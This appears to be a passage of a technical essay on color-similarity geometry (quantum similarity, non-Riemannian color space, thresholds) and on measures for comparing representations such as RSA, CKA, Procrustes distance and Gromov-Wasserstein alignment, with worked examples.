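*Progress and current challenges with the quantum similarity model* (Pothos, Barque-Duran et al., 2015) reviews a geometric model that represents each concept as a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, rather than as a point. The person's mental state is a vector. To compare *a* with *b*, the model projects this vector onto *a*'s subspace and then projects the result onto *b*'s. Similarity is the squared length of the final projection. Reversing the order of the projections generally changes this length, so similarity can be asymmetric.

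For example, North Korea could be a line and China, about which people know more, a plane, with a mental state that initially favors neither. If the line makes an angle of about 37° with the plane, the step from North Korea to China keeps 64% of the state's squared length. In the other direction, the state first lands somewhere in the plane. If it lands 45° away from the line's projection onto the plane, the step to North Korea keeps only 32%. The step from the line to the plane always keeps at least as much as the step back. If every concept is a line, the asymmetries reduce to one number per item, as before, except that the numbers multiply instead of adding. With planes, the asymmetries need not reduce in this way, so asymmetries that failed to cancel around a loop of three items would favor this model over an item bias.

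In 2023 Gunnar Epping and colleagues applied a quantum model to colors. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* (Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants in the experiment saw pairs of color patches and reported their similarity, and how the order of the patches often affected their answers. For example, red followed by pink can seem more or less similar than pink followed by red, according to Closer To Truth's *Tsuchiya's Relational Approach to Qualia*, a summary that Naotsugu Tsuchiya checked. Tsuchiya and colleagues take such effects as a sign that the relations between experiences themselves depend on order. They borrow only the mathematics of quantum theory and don't claim that quantum physics plays any special role in the brain.

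But the order of the stimuli can affect similarity judgments even if the distance between experiences is symmetric. A red patch changes how the eye responds to whatever comes next, so pink after red may look different from pink on its own. The first color can also change in memory before the second appears. In either case, people compare different pairs of experiences in the two orders, so their judgments can differ. Tversky's explanation from prominence also fits poorly here, since it is hard to say what people know about red that they don't know about pink.

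### Large differences and sums of small ones

The strongest evidence against the usual geometry of color concerns a property called additivity. Many color scientists have assumed that color space is Riemannian, which means that the distance between two colors is the length of the shortest path between them. If color B lies on the shortest path from A to C, the distance from A to C is the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C.

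Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*. People saw three grays and judged which of two was more similar to the third. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* reports that the experiment used 320 such triads, with 250 to 300 online responses for each. A model that only placed the grays along a line did clearly worse than one that also shrank large differences, which is the evidence for diminishing returns along the luminance axis.

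Diminishing returns do not violate the triangle inequality, since they only make the judged difference between two colors smaller than the sum of the differences through a color between them. Judged color difference could therefore be a distance, though not the length of a path. Bujack's group itself still uses a metric, and *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (2025) defines hue, saturation and lightness from a non-Riemannian one.

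The finding depends on B lying on the shortest path, because in any metric space a detour can be longer than the direct distance. Brainard notes in *Proximity matters*, a 2022 commentary, that Bujack and colleagues assumed this for the grays but didn't establish it. The assumption is plausible, since the shortest path from one gray to another is unlikely to pass through a color. Brainard also asks whether pooled answers could look non-Riemannian even if each person's were Riemannian, and leaves the question open. For the later study of green to pink and blue to orange, the experimenters chose the two lines where the shortest paths given by two standard difference formulas and by data on constant hue matched best. This makes the assumption more credible for those lines but doesn't prove it.

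*Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, which had 755 participants, also compared the two lines. A shrinking function fitted to one line predicted answers on the other less well. This counts against the idea that color has an ordinary geometry plus a single shrinking function. It also weakens the suggestion that the shrinkage happens only when people turn what they see into an answer, because simple shrinkage at that stage would depend on the size of the difference and not on whether the colors were pink or orange. But if one of the lines strays from the shortest path, the apparent shrinkage would differ between them for that reason alone.

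### Thresholds and rated differences

A quality space can be built from discrimination, as Rosenthal's is, or from judgments of relative similarity, as Clark's is. Whether the two methods give the same space depends on what is now called the geodesic hypothesis, which goes back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz. It holds that the difference between two colors is the smallest number of discrimination thresholds crossed by any path between them.

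Testing the geodesic hypothesis requires thresholds at every point and in every direction, and measuring them seemed until recently to take an impossible number of trials. Hong and colleagues first released a map of these thresholds for colors of equal luminance in 2025. They used an algorithm to choose about 6,000 trials per person, then a model that assumes internal noise changes smoothly from one color to the next. The model's predictions correlated at 0.84 on average with thresholds from another 6,000 held-out trials. Around each color the threshold forms a rough ellipse whose long axis tends to point toward gray. The geometry is Euclidean within a small enough region, but the map doesn't measure how different two colors look when they are far apart. Hong and colleagues don't test the geodesic hypothesis, and they caution that the shortest path between two colors of equal luminance might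 pass through lighter or darker ones.

Some evidence suggests that the geometry of thresholds extends to other tasks. In *Perceptual spaces and their symmetries*, Vattuone, Wachtler and Samengo (2020) built a metric for each observer from the smallest color difference at which the observer could tell a patch from its surround. The same metric also described well how people matched two patches on differently colored backgrounds. However, people in a matching task judge only when two colors look the same, so their matches are little evidence of how different red and green look.

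Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, measured color differences of intermediate size. For each of 35 reference colors, eight people adjusted a disk until it looked notably different in quality from the ring around it, a step about ten times as large as a threshold. The steps grew from mid-gray toward saturated colors, as thresholds do. The regions of similar color also grew steadily along the axis from black to white, and after matching for overall scale they had roughly three times the volume that the current industrial formula predicts. A display's colors divide into only 1,000 to 2,000 regions at this resolution, compared with millions in classical counts based on thresholds. A factor of ten in each of three dimensions accounts for most of that gap, so the counts are compatible with one geometry at two resolutions.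 Koenderink and colleagues nonetheless think the two resolutions might have different geometries.

*Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) reports that boundaries between color categories, such as blue and green, matter more as the differences between colors grow. In *A Quantitative Theory of Human Color Choices* (2013), Komarova and Jameson had 52 people pick the odd one out of three colors. Distances in CIELAB, a standard color space, explained 81% of their choices across all colors but only 66% among blues, and variation within and between observers didn't account for the rest.

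The geometry of similarity judgments also depends on the instructions. When Ennis and Zaidi asked observers for the color halfway between two others, the settings supported at best a projective geometry, which has straight lines but no midpoints. They then asked the same observers for the point halfway in redness-greenness and in blueness-yellowness, and the midpoints agreed and the settings were more precise. The stimuli were the same, so at least some of the geometry came from how people did the task, unless the instructions changed how the colors looked.

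Threshold distance and judged difference are therefore related, but nobody has shown that either determines the other. Until someone does, any mismatch between one person's thresholds and another's ratings may be due to the different methods used to measure them, even if the two people have the same representational structure.

### If the asymmetries belong to experience

Suppose one viewer rates the similarity of pink to red at 8 and of red to pink at 6, while another gives 6 and 8. Both averages are 7, and if the rest of their tables agree, the averaged tables are isometric. If the asymmetry is part of what the colors are like, these two viewers have different color experiences, and isometry between metric spaces is the wrong standard because distances are the same in both directions. The right standard would compare directed structures, requiring *s*′(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) = *s*(*a*, *b*)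 for every *ordered* pair, including each color paired with itself. Here *s* and *s*′ are the two viewers' similarity ratings, and *f* now matches the first viewer's colors with the second's. A weaker version would require only the same ranking of ordered pairs.

One could instead match the two viewers' features so that corresponding colors have corresponding features with the same salience. This is awkward for structuralists because they want the character of each color to come from its similarities, while the contrast model derives those similarities from the colors' features. *On the similarity of features* adds the objection that people pick out features by noticing similarities, so nobody can list the features in advance and independently of context.

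If the asymmetries come from judgment, researchers can still use a metric standard, provided they remove the biases and don't merely average over them. The evidence for color leans this way. The wording of a question can be expected to create or remove asymmetry, and adaptation and memory could explain the effect of order. Isometry would then be a coherent standard for comparing color experiences, although diminishing returns mean that these spaces are probably not Riemannian.

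In a better test, subjects would see both patches at once and judge how similar each is to the other. The displays would be brief so that identical pairs don't all get the same answer. If asymmetries remained and did not cancel around loops of three colors, a bias attached to each color could not explain them.

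## What representational similarity analysis, kernel alignment and Procrustes distance measure

A table of differences between 60 images has 1,770 entries, so researchers usually reduce the comparison of two such tables to one number. Three common ways to compute it are representational similarity analysis (RSA), centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance. The invariance class of each measure determines which pairs of systems get a perfect score, but two measures with the same invariance class can give very different scores to the other pairs.

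All three can start from the same data. Let *X* be a table with one row for each of *n* stimuli and one column for each unit (such as a neuron or an artificial unit) of the first system, and let *Y* be the corresponding table for the second system. Both tables list the stimuli in the same order, so the analyst has decided in advance to pair the first system's response to red, for example, with the second system's response to red. Label-free methods such as Gromov-Wasserstein alignment instead infer the pairing from the data.

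### Correlating distances

The RSA score for two systems takes three steps to compute:

1. For each system, compute the distance between its responses to every pair of stimuli.
2. List the distances above the diagonal of each table.
3. Correlate the two lists.

This avoids having to specify which neuron corresponds to which artificial unit. *Representational geometry* points out that such mappings are hard to establish and generally need a separate dataset.

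The analyst has to choose a distance. Euclidean distance doesn't change when all the responses rotate, reflect or shift together. Correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two response patterns, ignores how strongly the system responds to each stimulus overall, but it can change when all the responses rotate or shift together. Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after a recoding that makes the noise equal in every direction.

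The analyst must also choose a correlation. If the two lists of distances are *a* and *b*, with means *ā* and *b̄*, Pearson's correlation is

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²)

Pearson's correlation equals 1 when every distance in one table is a fixed positive multiple of the corresponding distance in the other, plus a fixed constant. Without the constant, this would be isometry up to scale. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the distances. It equals 1 exactly when the two rankings agree, so Spearman RSA uses ordinal equivalence as its standard.

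For the observer whose every color difference *d* became 10 + *d*/100, the Pearson correlation with the original differences is exactly 1, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change it. So switching from Spearman to Pearson doesn't rule out the extreme stretch that made rank order seem too lax a criterion.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because a brain scanner may distort the distances between patterns of neural activity nonlinearly. Because this reason concerns measurement, someone who thinks that the sizes of color differences are part of experience could still use ranks on brain scans, while regarding the result as incomplete.

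A model might predict only that animals resemble one another and differ from tools, which gives many pairs of items the same predicted distance. Spearman's correlation can favor such a simplified model over the true one, so Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ-a when models predict tied distances. Kendall's τ-a is the number of pairs of distances that have the same order in both tables, minus the number that have opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

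### Comparing inner products

Linear CKA compares tables of inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two responses is the sum, over all units, of one response multiplied by the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. The computation has four steps:

1. Subtract each unit's average response from its column, which centers the responses on the origin.
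2. For each system, compute the inner product of every pair of rows, including each row with itself. This gives the tables *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ.
3. Multiply the matching entries of *K* and *L* and add up the results.
4. Divide by the square root of the same sum for *K* with itself times the same sum for *L* with itself.

In symbols, with ‖*M*‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*,

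CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting or shifting either system's responses, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged. It equals 1 exactly when the two arrangements are isometric up to scale. We can compare six evenly spaced hues on a flat circle with the hues of the observer who sees nearly equal differences between them, placed in a space with the new distances. CKA between the two arrangements is about 0.63.

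Distances and inner products are closely related, because the squared distance between responses *x* and *y* is *x*·*x* + *y*·*y* − 2*x*·*y*. But CKA still differs from RSA with squared distances. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) explains that RSA on tables of similarities discards the diagonal and the average of the other entries, while CKA keeps the diagonal.

Analysts can also replace the inner product with another kernel, a function that scores how similar two responses are. A popular one is exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²). A small σ emphasizes nearby stimuli. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance, so that the score doesn't depend on overall scale. They found similar results with this kernel and the linear one in most experiments. With few stimuli, chance agreement inflates the usual estimate of CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*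 (2026) describes a corrected version whose value is near zero when agreement is no greater than chance.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, warn that centering, or subtracting the mean, assumes that shifts make no difference. That assumption may be wrong if zero activity has a special meaning in a system.

### Rotating one set of responses onto the other

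Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation:

*d*(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖

The minimum is over all orthogonal matrices *Q*, which are rotations with or without a reflection. To compute it, one centers both tables and, if the systems have different numbers of units, adds columns of zeros to the narrower table. The singular values *s*₁, *s*₂, … of *Y*ᵀ*X* measure how strongly the two systems vary together along matched directions. The squared distance is ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2Σ*s*ᵢ.

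This version uses isometry as its standard, since it is zero only if all distances are equal. If the analyst also allows one table to shrink or grow, the standard becomes isometry up to scale, and the share of the variation left unmatched is

1 − (Σ*s*ᵢ)² / (‖*X*‖² · ‖*Y*‖²)

Some researchers report the angle whose cosine is Σ*s*ᵢ/(‖*X*‖·‖*Y*‖), which also doesn't depend on scale.

The analyst can also forbid reflections when computing Procrustes distance. It can then distinguish an arrangement from its mirror image, which Euclidean RSA and linear CKA can't do because the two have all the same distances. This only works if the responses fill all the available dimensions. If there is a spare dimension, a rotation through it can turn an arrangement into its mirror image, just as you can flip a paper triangle over by lifting it off the table.

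| Measure, with Euclidean distances | Perfect score requires | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman RSA | same ranking of distances | ordinal equivalence |
| Pearson RSA | distances related by a positive multiple plus a constant | isometry up to scale, but laxer |
| Linear CKA | distances related by a positive multiple | isometry up to scale |
| Procrustes, no rescaling | equal distances | isometry |
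| Procrustes, with rescaling | distances related by a positive multiple | isometry up to scale |

CKA and scaled Procrustes distance are invariant to the same transformations but weigh partial agreement differently. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the *squared* singular values, so strong directions count for much more. Suppose two systems both respond strongly to lightness. One also responds to redness-greenness and the other to blueness-yellowness, each with a third of the spread of the lightness response, and the three features are uncorrelated across the stimuli. CKA is then 81/82, or 0.99, even though the systems share no hue dimension. Scaled Procrustes leaves 19% of the variation unmatched. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw only the CKA score would probably conclude that the two color structures were nearly the same.

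### Three stimuli on a line

The measures can even disagree about which of two systems is closer to a third. Suppose that each of three systems has a single unit and responds to the same three stimuli as follows:

- A: 0, 1, 3
- B: 0, 1, 10
- C: 0, 1.6, 3

The distances between the first and second stimuli, the second and third, and the first and third are 1, 2 and 3 in A; 1, 9 and 10 in B; and 1.6, 1.4 and 3 in C. A and B rank the distances identically, so their Spearman correlation is 1. In C the two shorter distances switch places, which lowers the correlation with A to 0.5. By Spearman RSA, B is therefore closer to A than C is.

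With a single unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the positions themselves. After centering, A is at −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67, and its squares sum to 4.667. The squares of B sum to 60.667 and those of C to 4.507. The products of A's positions with B's sum to 16.333, and with C's to 4.467. So:

- CKA of A and B: 16.333² / (4.667 × 60.667) = 0.942
- CKA of A and C: 4.467² / (4.667 × 4.507) = 0.949

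C is closer than B by both CKA and scaled Procrustes, which leaves 5.8% of the variation unmatched for B and 5.1% for C. With one unit, the unmatched share is always 1 minus CKA, so the Procrustes result isn't independent support for C.

| Comparison with A | B | C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman RSA | 1.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Pearson RSA | 0.912 | 0.803 | B |
| Pearson RSA on squared distances | 0.885 | 0.897 | C |
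| Linear CKA | 0.942 | 0.949 | C |
| Unmatched after scaled Procrustes | 5.8% | 5.1% | C |

Once scale is ignored, the three systems differ only in the position of the middle stimulus, which lies 33% of the way along the line in A, 10% in B and 53% in C. CKA and Procrustes depend on how far it has moved from its position in A, which is slightly less in C than in B. Spearman RSA depends only on whether it has crossed the midpoint, where the two shorter distances change order. If the middle stimulus in C moved from 1.49 to 1.51, C's Spearman correlation with A would drop from 1 to 0.5, while its CKA with A would drop only from 0.966 to 0.963. More stimuli would make such jumps smaller, since three distances allow only four Spearman scores.

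Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the distances. It lowers B's score because B's two longer distances are almost equal, and it raises C's because C's two shorter distances have only just switched. B still scores higher, but if the analyst squares the distances first, C does. Squaring never affects Spearman's correlation, because it doesn't change the ranking. So if a report gives an "RSA" result without naming both the distance measure and the correlation, readers can't tell which system was closer.

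### Why not allow every linear map?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, treats two sets of responses as the same if an invertible linear map turns one into the other. Such a map can rotate, stretch and shear a space, but can't flatten it into fewer dimensions. This is close to the standard based on mixing lights, which permits squashing a round color disk into an ellipse. Linear regression, which predicts one system's responses from weighted sums of the other's, is similarly permissive.

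Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued for this invariance in 2017. If a linear map changes one layer of a network, the next layer can apply the inverse map, and the network's output stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues rejected the invariance.

The first is a theorem about measures whose scores don't change when an invertible linear map is applied to the responses. If a network has at least as many units as there are stimuli, and no response is a weighted sum of the others, such a map can move the responses to any other positions that meet the same condition. All these arrangements therefore get the same score. For example, if a thousand-unit network responds to five colors, such a measure generally can't distinguish an ordered ring of hues from a scrambled one.

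Their other reasons concern how networks learn. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes the result. Networks trained from different random starting points also develop similar directions of greatest variation. A measure that allows every linear map gives two networks that match only in these directions the same score as two that match only in directions with very little variation.

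The facts about training have little bearing on a debate about experience. But a structuralist can reject the invariance for a simpler reason. Stretching a color space can make orange closer to green than to red, and a measure that ignores such changes isn't measuring similarity structure. One could reply that the next stage of processing might undo the stretch. The question would then be whether the responses or their later use determines the relevant distances.

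### Why a true metric helps

A regression score depends on which system predicts which, so it isn't symmetric. RSA and CKA are symmetric, but subtracting their scores from 1, the usual way to turn them into distances, can produce distances that violate the triangle inequality. In the example, 1 − CKA is 0.058 between A and B and 0.051 between A and C, but 0.206 between B and C, which is more than the other two combined.

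Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, wanted to rule out violations of the triangle inequality because many methods for grouping data rely on it. They found at least one violation for 14 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions under Spearman RSA, and for 17 under a score related to CCA. They also found at least one violation under the CCA-related score for about 10% of the 100,000 pairs of artificial networks they sampled.

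One simple remedy is to use an angle. The Procrustes angle is 13.9° between A and B, 13.1° between A and C, and 27.0° between B and C. The third angle is exactly the sum of the first two because B and C depart from A in opposite directions. More generally, Williams and colleagues show that the best-fit distance is a metric if the allowed transformations are isometries and form a group, meaning that combining or reversing them gives another allowed transformation. Arbitrary linear maps aren't isometries, so to allow them, one first rescales the responses to vary equally in every direction and then rotates them. A partial rescaling gives measures between Procrustes and CCA. The more permissive measures need more stimuli to give a stable result, because a flexible fit can match noise.

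A criterion of sameness based on a true metric limits how far apart two representations can be when both count as the same as a third. Suppose researchers compare each person's color space with the group average and count the two as the same if the distance between them is below some tolerance. With a true metric, the color spaces of any two people who pass are less than twice the tolerance apart. Subtracting CKA from 1 gives no such guarantee, as B and C show.

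### What one score implies about another

Procrustes distance, like CKA, can be computed from tables of inner products alone, without the responses themselves. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) uses the fact that Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance, which is defined directly on such tables. It also proves that Procrustes distance, after suitable normalization, constrains how differently decoders fitted to the two systems behave, on average across the quantities one might decode. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that the distance satisfies the triangle inequality even when the systems have different numbers of units.

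Yamins and Nayebi prove that near-perfect linear CKA forces a low scaled Procrustes error. If CKA is *c*, the unmatched share of the second system's variation is at most

√(2*r*(1 − *c*)) · ‖*L*‖ / tr(*L*)

Here *L* is the second system's table of inner products, tr(*L*) is the sum of its diagonal, and *r* is the number of independent directions in which the two tables differ after rescaling. For the two systems that share lightness but no dimension of hue, *r* is 2 and the bound is 20%, just above the actual 19%. A "near-perfect" CKA therefore has to be very close to 1 for the bound to be small. For similar systems with a CKA of 0.9999, the bound would be just under 2%.

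A low Procrustes error in turn guarantees a good regression fit, because a rotation with rescaling is one of the maps that regression may use. But even a perfect regression fit does not guarantee a low Procrustes error. Yamins and Nayebi describe two networks that rely on the same two uncorrelated features. The first has *M* copies of a unit for one feature and a single unit for the other, and the second has these numbers swapped. Each network's responses predict the other's perfectly, and both networks can compute the same output. But their linear CKA is 2*M*/(*M*² + 1), which is 0.8 for two copies, 0.2 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

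Yamins and Nayebi regard the extra copies as irrelevant to the task, and propose counting each distinct feature once before applying RSA or CKA. It is less clear whether a structuralist should do the same. Suppose the features are lightness and redness-greenness. The copies then make differences in lightness dominate one system's geometry, while differences in hue dominate the other's. If distances between responses determine how similar colors look, the two systems differ greatly. A structuralist who counts the systems as the same because they share the same distinct features has to deny that these distances are the relevant structure.

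Changes that preserve the rank order of the distances can also affect CKA. Taking the square roots of A's distances gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, which form a right triangle instead of a line. Spearman RSA between the triangle and A is still 1, but linear CKA is 0.96. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) analyzes this dependence and contrasts CKA with neighbor overlap, the share of each stimulus's nearest neighbors that two systems have in common. Neighbor overlap doesn't change under any transformation that preserves the order of the distances. Two systems that rank all distances alike therefore have the same nearest neighbors for every stimulus, but systems with the same nearest neighbors can still rank the distances differently.

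### Neighbors, loops and topological RSA

None of these measures tests whether two representations have the same topology. In *The topology of representational geometry*, Brown and Farivar (2025) sampled 1,000 points from a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and projected them onto a flat ring. The torus has two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube, while the ring has only one. The Spearman correlation between their tables of pairwise distances was still 0.986.

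Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, proposed topological RSA to make such differences more visible. The analyst picks a lower threshold *l* and an upper threshold *u*, and replaces each distance *d* with:

- 0, if *d* is at most *l*
- (*d* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), if *d* is between *l* and *u*
- 1, if *d* is at least *u*

With *l* at zero and *u* at the largest distance, this is ordinary RSA up to scale. When the thresholds almost coincide, the table shows little more than which stimuli are neighbors. Lin and Kriegeskorte compress small distances because these are mostly noise, and large ones because moving two perfectly distinguishable stimuli farther apart doesn't make them more distinguishable. The second reason is weaker for experience, because people can easily tell red from both orange and green, yet green looks more different from red than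 orange does.

Whether A, B and C count as having the same structure depends on the thresholds for treating stimuli as neighbors. If only the closest pair in each system counts, A and B link the first two stimuli, while C links the last two. If the two closest pairs count, all three systems link the stimuli in the same chain.

A further version links nearby stimuli and measures the shortest path through the links. Lin and Kriegeskorte tested it on simulated responses shaped like a figure eight. The figure was either flat or bent, and its two strands either met in the middle or narrowly missed. Ordinary distances mostly distinguished flat figures from bent ones. Path lengths were more sensitive to whether the strands met, because a crossing creates shortcuts between many pairs of points.

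On real data the gain was smaller. Using brain scans of 24 people who viewed 62 images, Lin and Kriegeskorte tried to identify a brain region in one person from the tables of the others. Tables that emphasized topology did about as well as those that emphasized geometry. The two kinds also did about equally well at identifying the layers of neural networks when noise was low, but geometry did better at higher noise. These tests show that much of the detail in the distances isn't needed to recognize a region, but not whether that detail makes a difference to experience.

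Brown and Farivar object that topological RSA never computes a true topological property, such as the number of loops, and use persistent homology instead. This method links all points closer than some radius, increases the radius step by step, and records when each loop appears and when it fills in. Loops that last over a wide range of radii are likely to be real. Any topological claim about a finite sample depends on an assumption about the gaps between points, and persistent homology makes that assumption explicit. But it discards the points' labels, so a hue circle with its colors in scrambled order would still count as the same ring.

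### Distances along the surface

The responses to a continuous range of stimuli often form a curved surface, and the distance between two responses can be measured straight through the surrounding space or along the surface. RSA, CKA and Procrustes normally use the straight-line distance. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, argue that the geometry within the surface is more informative about what a network computes. If one network's responses form a flat sheet and another's form the same sheet rolled up, the distances along the surface are equal, but the straight-line distances are very different.

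They prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. When the sheet is wound into a tube *k* times, its scaled Procrustes distance from the flat sheet is √(1 − 4/(*k*²π² + 1)). This distance is 0.80 for one turn and 0.98 for three, where 1 is the maximum. Conversely, tiny but very rapid ripples barely move any point but greatly change lengths along the surface.

Their method, metric similarity analysis, computes how far each network's response moves when a stimulus changes slightly in each direction. For each stimulus, it then finds the directions in which one network stretches these small steps most and least relative to the other. The local distance is 1 minus the ratio of the smallest stretch to the largest, and the final score averages this over all stimuli. If one network doubles every small step in hue relative to the other but leaves steps in lightness alone, the distance is 1 − 1/2 =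 0.5.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained small networks in two regimes to sort points on a square into classes. Networks with small initial weights learned to concentrate points around the class centers, while those with large initial weights stayed close to their random starting state. The two kinds of network were nearly identical by Procrustes distance, but by metric similarity analysis they were much less similar than networks within one regime that differed only in their random start.

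However, the method's standard is weaker than isometry along the surface. If one network stretches the steps around a stimulus equally in every direction, the score doesn't change, even if the amount of stretching varies from place to place. A person who discriminated blues more finely, equally in all directions, would therefore count as having the same color structure as everyone else. On a one-dimensional range, such as a scale of grays or a circle of hues, there is only one direction to stretch, so any two systems get a perfect score. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge this limit, and their framework also allows a local distance that depends on scale. The method also requires either the network's function or densely sampled responses, while RSA and CKA can work with a few dozen stimuli.

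For color, the evidence for diminishing returns favors straight-line distance over distance along the surface, which is the natural choice for anyone who accepts the geodesic hypothesis and measures large differences by counting thresholds. People judge the difference between two distant colors to be smaller than the sum of the small steps between them. Straight-line distances across a curved surface also fall short of that sum, because a straight line between two points is shorter than the path along the surface. This resemblance doesn't establish that the brain's responses to color curve in the required way, but it is a reason not to assume that people experience distance along the surface.

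## Gromov-Wasserstein alignment and the comparison of color experience

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance all pair responses by stimulus. This is harmless for many purposes, but not for asking whether tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another. In such a case, called an inverted spectrum, the two people's responses to the same stimulus would not correspond. Genji Kawakita and colleagues point out in a workshop abstract, *Is my "red" your "red"?*, that pairing experiences by stimulus rules out in advance that my "red" could be your "blue".

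If two observers have the same circle of six evenly spaced hues, RSA gives them a score of 1. Pairing each hue in the first circle with the next one in the second (red with yellow, yellow with green, and so on) also gives a score of 1. Twelve pairings preserve every distance: six rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and six reflections. An analyst who tries only the pairing given by the labels will not discover that eleven others fit equally well.

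The alternative is to hide the labels, search for the pairing that best preserves the distances, and then check whether it pairs red with red. Researchers call this unsupervised alignment, and for color they usually do it by minimizing the Gromov-Wasserstein distance (GWD).

### Finding the best match

For two dissimilarity matrices *D* and *D*′,

GWD = min over Γ of Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

The sum runs over all colors *i* and *j* in the first structure and all colors *k* and *l* in the second. Γ is a transport plan, a table with a row for each color in the first structure and a column for each color in the second. Each of the *n* colors in the first structure starts with a weight of 1/*n*, and Γᵢₖ is how much of that weight the plan moves from color *i* to color *k*. Each color in the second structure must end up with a total weight of 1/*n*.

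If the plan sends *i* to *k* and *j* to *l*, the difference between *i* and *j* should equal the difference between *k* and *l*. The formula squares any gap between these two differences and weights it by the product of the amounts of sand moved from *i* to *k* and from *j* to *l*. It never compares a color in one structure directly with a color in the other.

A plan may split a color among several others, so Γᵢₖ behaves like a probability that *i* corresponds to *k*. If both structures have the same number of points and their distances are Euclidean, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one pairing, so splitting gives no advantage. The GWD is zero only if the two structures are isometric. Researchers usually rescale both distance tables first, so the criterion becomes isometry up to scale.

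The minimum is hard to find because 93 colors have about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one pairings, too many to try. An algorithm instead starts from a random plan and improves it step by step until no small change lowers the cost. It may then be stuck at a local minimum, a plan with a lower cost than similar plans but a higher cost than some very different one. One remedy is to start again many times. Another is to subtract ε*H*(Γ) from the cost, where *H*(Γ) = −ΣΓᵢₖ log Γᵢₖ is the entropy of the plan, which is high when the plan spreads each color over many others. A large ε favors such plans and removes some of the bad minima, while a small one allows sharp pairings. Since nobody knows the best ε beforehand, the analyst tries hundreds of values and keeps the plan with the lowest GWD, computed without the entropy term.

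The analysis up to this point does not use labels. The analyst now uses them to calculate the top-1 matching rate, which is the proportion of colors in the first structure that send their largest share to the color with the same label in the second. The top-5 rate counts a color as matched if the correct partner is among the five that receive the most. The analyst should choose the plan by its GWD, because choosing the run with the highest matching rate would mean using the labels both to find the match and to check it.

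### Overriding the labels

Systems A and C, with three stimuli at 0, 1, 3 and at 0, 1.6, 3, are small enough to align by hand. Dividing each system's distances by the largest gives:

| Pair of stimuli in A | Distance in A | Distance in C, labeled pairing | Distance in C, end points swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| first and second | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| second and third | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.533 |
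| first and third | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared gaps | | 0.080 | 0.036 |

The other four pairings have costs of at least 0.35, so the best match pairs the first stimulus in A with the third in C, despite their different labels. (The full formula counts every pair twice and multiplies by 1/9, which makes the two costs 0.018 and 0.008.) Only the middle stimulus is matched with its counterpart, so the matching rate is one in three, the average for random pairing.

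Swapping the end points gives the best alignment because it restores the rank order of the distances, which the labeled pairing breaks. In general, if a one-to-one pairing puts all the distances in two tables in the same rank order, no other such pairing gives a smaller sum of squared differences, because that sum is smallest when the distances are matched in order of size.

System B, with stimuli at 0, 1 and 10, ranks its distances as A does, so its labeled pairing is the best one and its matching rate with A is 100%. But the distortion of that pairing is 0.109, about three times that of the best match between A and C. C is therefore closer to A by GWD, while B is closer by matching rate, because GWD measures departure from isometry up to scale and the matching rate is more like a test of rank order.

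The matching rate can also change abruptly. If the middle stimulus in C moved from 1.49 to 1.51, the rate would drop from 100% to 33%, while the GWD would hardly change.

Preparing the data differently changes the criterion again. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) aligns human emotional responses to videos with those of AI models that handle both text and images. Before the alignment, the researchers gave the two tables the same distribution of similarity values to remove differences of scale and bias, so only the ranking of the similarities matters. A and B would then match perfectly, and so would A and C with the end points swapped. To interpret a low "GWD", a reader therefore needs to know how the analyst prepared the tables.

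### Color structures with typical and atypical vision

The laboratories of Masafumi Oizumi at the University of Tokyo and Naotsugu Tsuchiya at Monash University use this method in what they call the qualia structure paradigm. "Qualia" here means the qualities of experience, whether or not they are private or intrinsic. The researchers first estimate the relations among a person's experiences from many similarity judgments, then align the resulting structures without labels.

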